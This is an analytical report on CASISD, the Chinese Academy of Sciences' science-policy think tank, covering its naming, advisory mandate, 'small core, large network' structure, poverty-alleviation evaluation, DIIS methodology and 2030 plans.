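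In the Chinese name, 科技战略咨询研究院, the word 咨询 ("consulting") is better translated as "advice" because it does not mean commercial consultancy here. The yearbook uses the same word for the advisory role of the Academic Divisions. The English name, Institutes of Science and Development, leaves out both strategy and advice and adds "development", which is not in the Chinese name. English readers could easily miss that this is an advisory body.

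CASISD's history does not explain the plural "Institutes", which may refer to the five smaller research institutes inside the organisation. The Chinese name has no plural, but it marks a change in rank. IPM was a 研究所, the usual word for a single institute, while CASISD is a 研究院, which usually means something larger. CAS has no standard translation for 研究院, and its mathematics 研究院 is an "Academy" in English. Pan's English title also varies. The *Bulletin* called him "Director-General" in 2017, while Oxford TMCD calls him "President".

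## What the mandate and structure became

IPM was a research institute that also gave advice, but CAS wanted CASISD to make advice its main job and to do research because good advice depends on it. In the 2017 interview, Pan Jiaofeng said that academic institutes with a think tank role would have to change what they studied, how they worked, what they produced and how they evaluated it.

| | IPM | CASISD |
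|---|---|---|
| Whom it serves | Government departments, local authorities and CAS | The central leadership, the government, CAS and its Academic Divisions |
| What it produces | Mainly academic papers, commissioned studies and foresight work | Policy reports, monthly bulletins and annual reports, as well as academic papers |
| How it works | One institute with its own staff and projects | A small staff that draws on members and institutes across CAS |
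| Who judges it | Probably CAS, through its regular evaluation of institutes | Also the national pilot, through its assessment of CAS |

IPM already advised ministries, provinces and its own academy, so the clients changed least. CASISD gained a formal duty to the academy's elected members and, through the pilot, a route to the central leadership. The scope of the advice grew more. Pan wanted think tanks to study a problem before officials decide, advise on the options while they are deciding, and evaluate the results afterwards as a third party. He also argued that many research units know their own field in depth, but that deciding how China should develop science as a whole takes broader study, which was CASISD's job.

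### Supporting the members and pooling the work

CASISD has two roles, according to *Center for Carbon Neutrality Strategy* (2022), a CAS page about one of the institute's research centres. It supports the Academic Divisions in their work as China's highest advisory body in science and technology, and it serves as a "comprehensive integration platform" for the academy's think tank work.

The members of the Academic Divisions are working scientists, so CASISD can provide the full-time staff to collect data, compare foreign policies and turn a panel's discussion into a report that officials can use.

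The pooling role is meant to address the academy's complaint that its resources were scattered. CASISD says it should help CAS make full use of its "trinity role" as a research institution, a body of elected members and an educational institution. Pooling is probably the harder job, because CASISD is one institute among more than 100 and has no obvious power to make another institute lend it a specialist.

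That authority lies higher up. At the September 2020 press conference that Lu reported, Xie Pengyun, head of the academy's planning bureau, said CAS had formed a council for its science and technology think tank. The Academic Divisions lead it, and it draws on the expertise of all the members and institutes. This may be the council that CASISD formed in June 2016, or a separate body above it.

Xie also said that CAS had built a system with a "small core, large network" (小核心、大网络). The core is CASISD's permanent staff, and the network is everyone else at CAS who can contribute to a project. At the end of 2018 the core had 211 people, about 0.3 percent of the academy's staff, and a newer figure is hard to find. The system lets a small institute draw on specialists in almost any science without employing them. But it depends on busy scientists agreeing to do policy work, which probably does little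 for their scientific careers.

### Blocks and research fields

On its website, CASISD divides itself into blocks (板块). Apart from management, the main ones are research, support for the Academic Divisions, the combination of research with education, and exchange and communication. The first three correspond closely to the academy's "trinity". The site lists the China science centre of the International Eurasian Academy of Sciences separately.

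CASISD lists five research fields:

- strategy for developing science and technology
- science, technology and innovation policy
- strategy for sustainable development and "ecological civilisation", the Chinese government's term for development that protects the environment
- quantitative forecasting and foresight analysis
- strategic intelligence on science and technology, together with data platforms

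Strategy and policy were IPM's main subjects, and its foresight work goes back at least to the 20-year study that Mu Rongping led there. Forecasting and strategic intelligence are also on CASISD's list, but in 2006 the academy's main units for them were the Center for Forecasting Science and the National Science Library, both outside IPM. Their inclusion is some of the best evidence that CASISD did bring together work from across the academy. However, the library still has its own intelligence department, so CAS may have duplicated some of this work instead of moving it.

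CASISD also sets up centres for particular national priorities. Its carbon neutrality centre, for example, develops theories and methods for bringing China's carbon dioxide emissions to a peak and then to net zero.

### Bulletins, reports and explaining policy

CASISD has two regular bulletins, one on the frontiers of science and technology and one on science policy and advice. The online archive starts with six issues from 2014, before CAS had set up CASISD in any form. Six issues would be consistent with a monthly bulletin that began in July 2014, when the national leading group approved the Pioneering Initiative, which included a promise of monthly bulletins.

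The first 16 items in the archive for the opening issue of 2025 are all about Europe and North America. Their subjects include $2.55 billion from the US Department of Energy for clean energy research, a US government framework for the use of AI in critical infrastructure, a French project on quantum photonic devices and a British early-warning system for pandemics. Judging by the headlines, the bulletin mostly reports what other governments fund and plan, which gives Chinese officials useful background but falls short of advice.

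Some of the annual reports are older. In the preface to its 2025 report on high technology (*2025 高技术发展报告*), CAS traces three series to the turn of the century, one each on science, high technology and sustainable development. It started them to give decision-makers regular background on research in China and abroad, and to inform the public. CAS says the reports profoundly influenced policy, but this is difficult to check. The university school that IPM hosted listed reports on high technology and sustainable development among its 2015 publications, so CASISD very likely inherited some of this work.

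Pan also wanted think tanks to explain policy to the public, because most people find government documents hard to read. He said he had helped draft some of these documents, and that the responsible departments then suggested he interpret them as an expert. In his view, the public accepts an explanation more easily from a think tank than from the government. He is probably right, but partly because people assume the expert was not involved in making the policy.

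Pan also hoped for a "revolving door" through which experienced officials would join think tanks and think tank researchers would move into government. IPM had trained researchers, but Pan wanted people who could also work on decisions.

### The poverty evaluation

From 2016 to 2020, CAS carried out the yearly outside evaluation of "targeted poverty alleviation" (精准扶贫), the national campaign that aimed help at individual poor households. This is the largest example of the wider mandate, and it has little to do with science policy. Such an evaluation has to establish whether officials found the right households and whether the gains they reported were real.

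By Xie's figures, the teams surveyed more than 4,000 villages in central and western China, an average of seven or eight per county. They also carried out full censuses of three counties that CAS considered typical. A sample of villages can miss poor households, and a full count lets researchers estimate how many. But three counties is a small number, and a county that seems typical may not have the worst problems.

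Xie said the work had produced a valuable scientific archive on the campaign's results. In Lu's account of the press conference, Xie gave no findings, such as how often the teams contradicted local officials. That figure would be a better indication of the evaluation's value than the number of villages.

The project fits the last of Pan's three stages, evaluation after a decision, and shows how far the academy's think tank work now extends beyond science. It also shows why a small core needs a large network, since an institute of about 200 people could hardly have surveyed hundreds of villages a year alone, and the academy's geography institute had specialists in rural poverty by 2000. Xie credited the evaluation to CAS without naming CASISD, which may have led the work, coordinated it or only contributed to it, so the evaluation is better evidence of CAS's abilities as a think tank than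 of CASISD's.

### DIIS and the attempt to build a discipline

Pan believed that think tanks everywhere lacked proper methods, and that this was the most serious threat to the quality of their research. He and his team spent two years developing a remedy, which CAS announced in *Top Chinese Science Think Tank Proposes New Ways to Improve Think Tank Research* (2019). They called it DIIS, for data, information, intelligence and solution, the four steps of a study. Researchers collect data, extract information from them, combine it with expert judgement to reach an assessment ("intelligence"), and propose a solution.

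The full model is a cube whose three axes are the step in the research process, the type of method, and the project's orientation (towards a problem, evidence or science). A researcher locates a task on these axes to find suitable tools or standards.

CAS gives two examples. A researcher who wants to know what certain data mean, as part of a general analysis, would find three tools:

- the analytic hierarchy process, which ranks options by comparing them in pairs
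- patent mapping, which charts patents by technology and owner
- utility functions, which express preferences as numbers

A manager who needs principles for designing a solution in an evidence-oriented project would find feasibility, reliability and rigour.

This is a sensible checklist, especially for people new to the work. But the tools are much older than DIIS, and almost any project should be feasible, reliable and rigorous. CAS's announcement doesn't mention any trial in which teams using DIIS gave better advice than other teams. In 2017 Pan had complained that think tank reports were too academic, so a book of theory was an odd response. But the book does address two of his other complaints, that reports lacked data and workable proposals, since DIIS starts with data and ends with a solution.

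According to the Bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Book Launch* (2021), Springer published an English edition of the DIIS book, which uses ideas from operations research, systems theory and cybernetics to define a standard workflow and quality standards. In 2020 the team proposed a second approach, the "double helix" methodology. Pan argues in *New Methodology Lays Groundwork for High-quality Think Tank Development* that such methods move the field towards becoming a discipline, called "think tank science and engineering". A series of conferences on this subject had reached its fifth meeting by September 2024, according to CASISD.

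A discipline would give the graduate programme CASISD inherited from IPM a subject of its own. It would also let staff treat policy reports as part of a recognised science instead of a distraction from one. Much of the published case for the discipline comes from Pan's team, so its standing elsewhere is less certain.

### First of nine

The council of national high-end think tanks did a general assessment of the pilot in 2019. According to Xie, CAS came first among the nine comprehensive think tanks. There had been ten before the 2018 merger.

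Xie's narrower claim is more reliable than the one in CASISD's English history, where the institute says it "ranked top in the comprehensive assessment" of the pilot organisations on behalf of CAS. Most readers would take this to mean first among all 24 members, because the English version leaves out the category of think tank. In Chinese, Xie used almost the same word for the category (综合性智库) as for the assessment (综合评估).

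Neither account gives scores, criteria or the order of the other eight, and both come from CAS. The result is probably genuine, since an official would have been rash to invent a first place at a State Council press conference. But it is hard to interpret, because the nine included Xinhua News Agency and the National Defence University, whose work has little in common with the academy's. A high rank shows that CAS did well by the programme's own standards, but does not show whether the advice was correct, whether leaders acted on it, or how much of the credit belongs to CASISD.

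The assessment still changed CASISD's incentives. Like other CAS institutes, IPM could build a reputation on papers and grants. CASISD now claims influence in decision-making, academic work, society and international affairs. If it wants to do well in all four, it has good reason to spend time on officials and the media as well as on research.

### The plan for 2030 and the new national title

In July 2020 CAS convened an advisory committee to review the first phase of the Pioneering Initiative. As Lu reported, the committee agreed unanimously that the academy had met all of the phase's goals, including largely completing the high-level think tank.

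China Daily's *Scholars, industry insiders call for a responsible, scientific, credible think tank research system* reports that CAS proposed in 2024 to establish a national high-level science and technology think tank by 2030, citing Wang Zhenyu, an official at a research support centre under the Academic Divisions. The Pioneering Initiative also ends in 2030, and the aim is close to the one Xi set in 2013.

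On 15 April 2025, CASISD and the bureau that serves the Academic Divisions met to discuss how to carry out the 2030 plan, according to CASISD's home page. The joint meeting suggests that they share responsibility for the plan, which fits CASISD's supporting role.

That September CAS also issued a proposal on responsible think tank research. Wang said it was meant to standardise the values of Chinese think tanks and how they manage their results. It addresses the writing of several reports on the same topic, confusion over authorship, and the use of AI. The first two problems could easily arise in a large network, where several institutes may study the same question and many people may contribute to one report.

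CASISD gives AI a limited place in its own account of its work, mainly as a tool for research. None of its five research fields is specifically about AI, although in April 2025 its home page carried a headline about a "new paradigm" of think tank research with AI.

Pan was still president in late 2025, more than eight years after the *Bulletin* introduced him as the first person to hold the post.

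The larger change came in 2025, when the academy itself officially became the "National S&T Think Tank", according to CAS's own account in *CAS Releases Think Tank Outputs in Beijing* (2026). CAS presented its first major results under that title on 9 July 2026. The Academic Divisions lead the work, and four of their committees each oversee one area: policy advice, academic excellence, scientific culture and public engagement with science. The planned products include members' policy proposals, a forum on the frontiers of science, lecture tours and an exhibition on scientists' lives.

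CAS does not mention CASISD in its account of the event, more likely because the institute has a supporting role than because it lost duties. Three of the four areas are outside policy advice, and the elected members are the natural people to present them.
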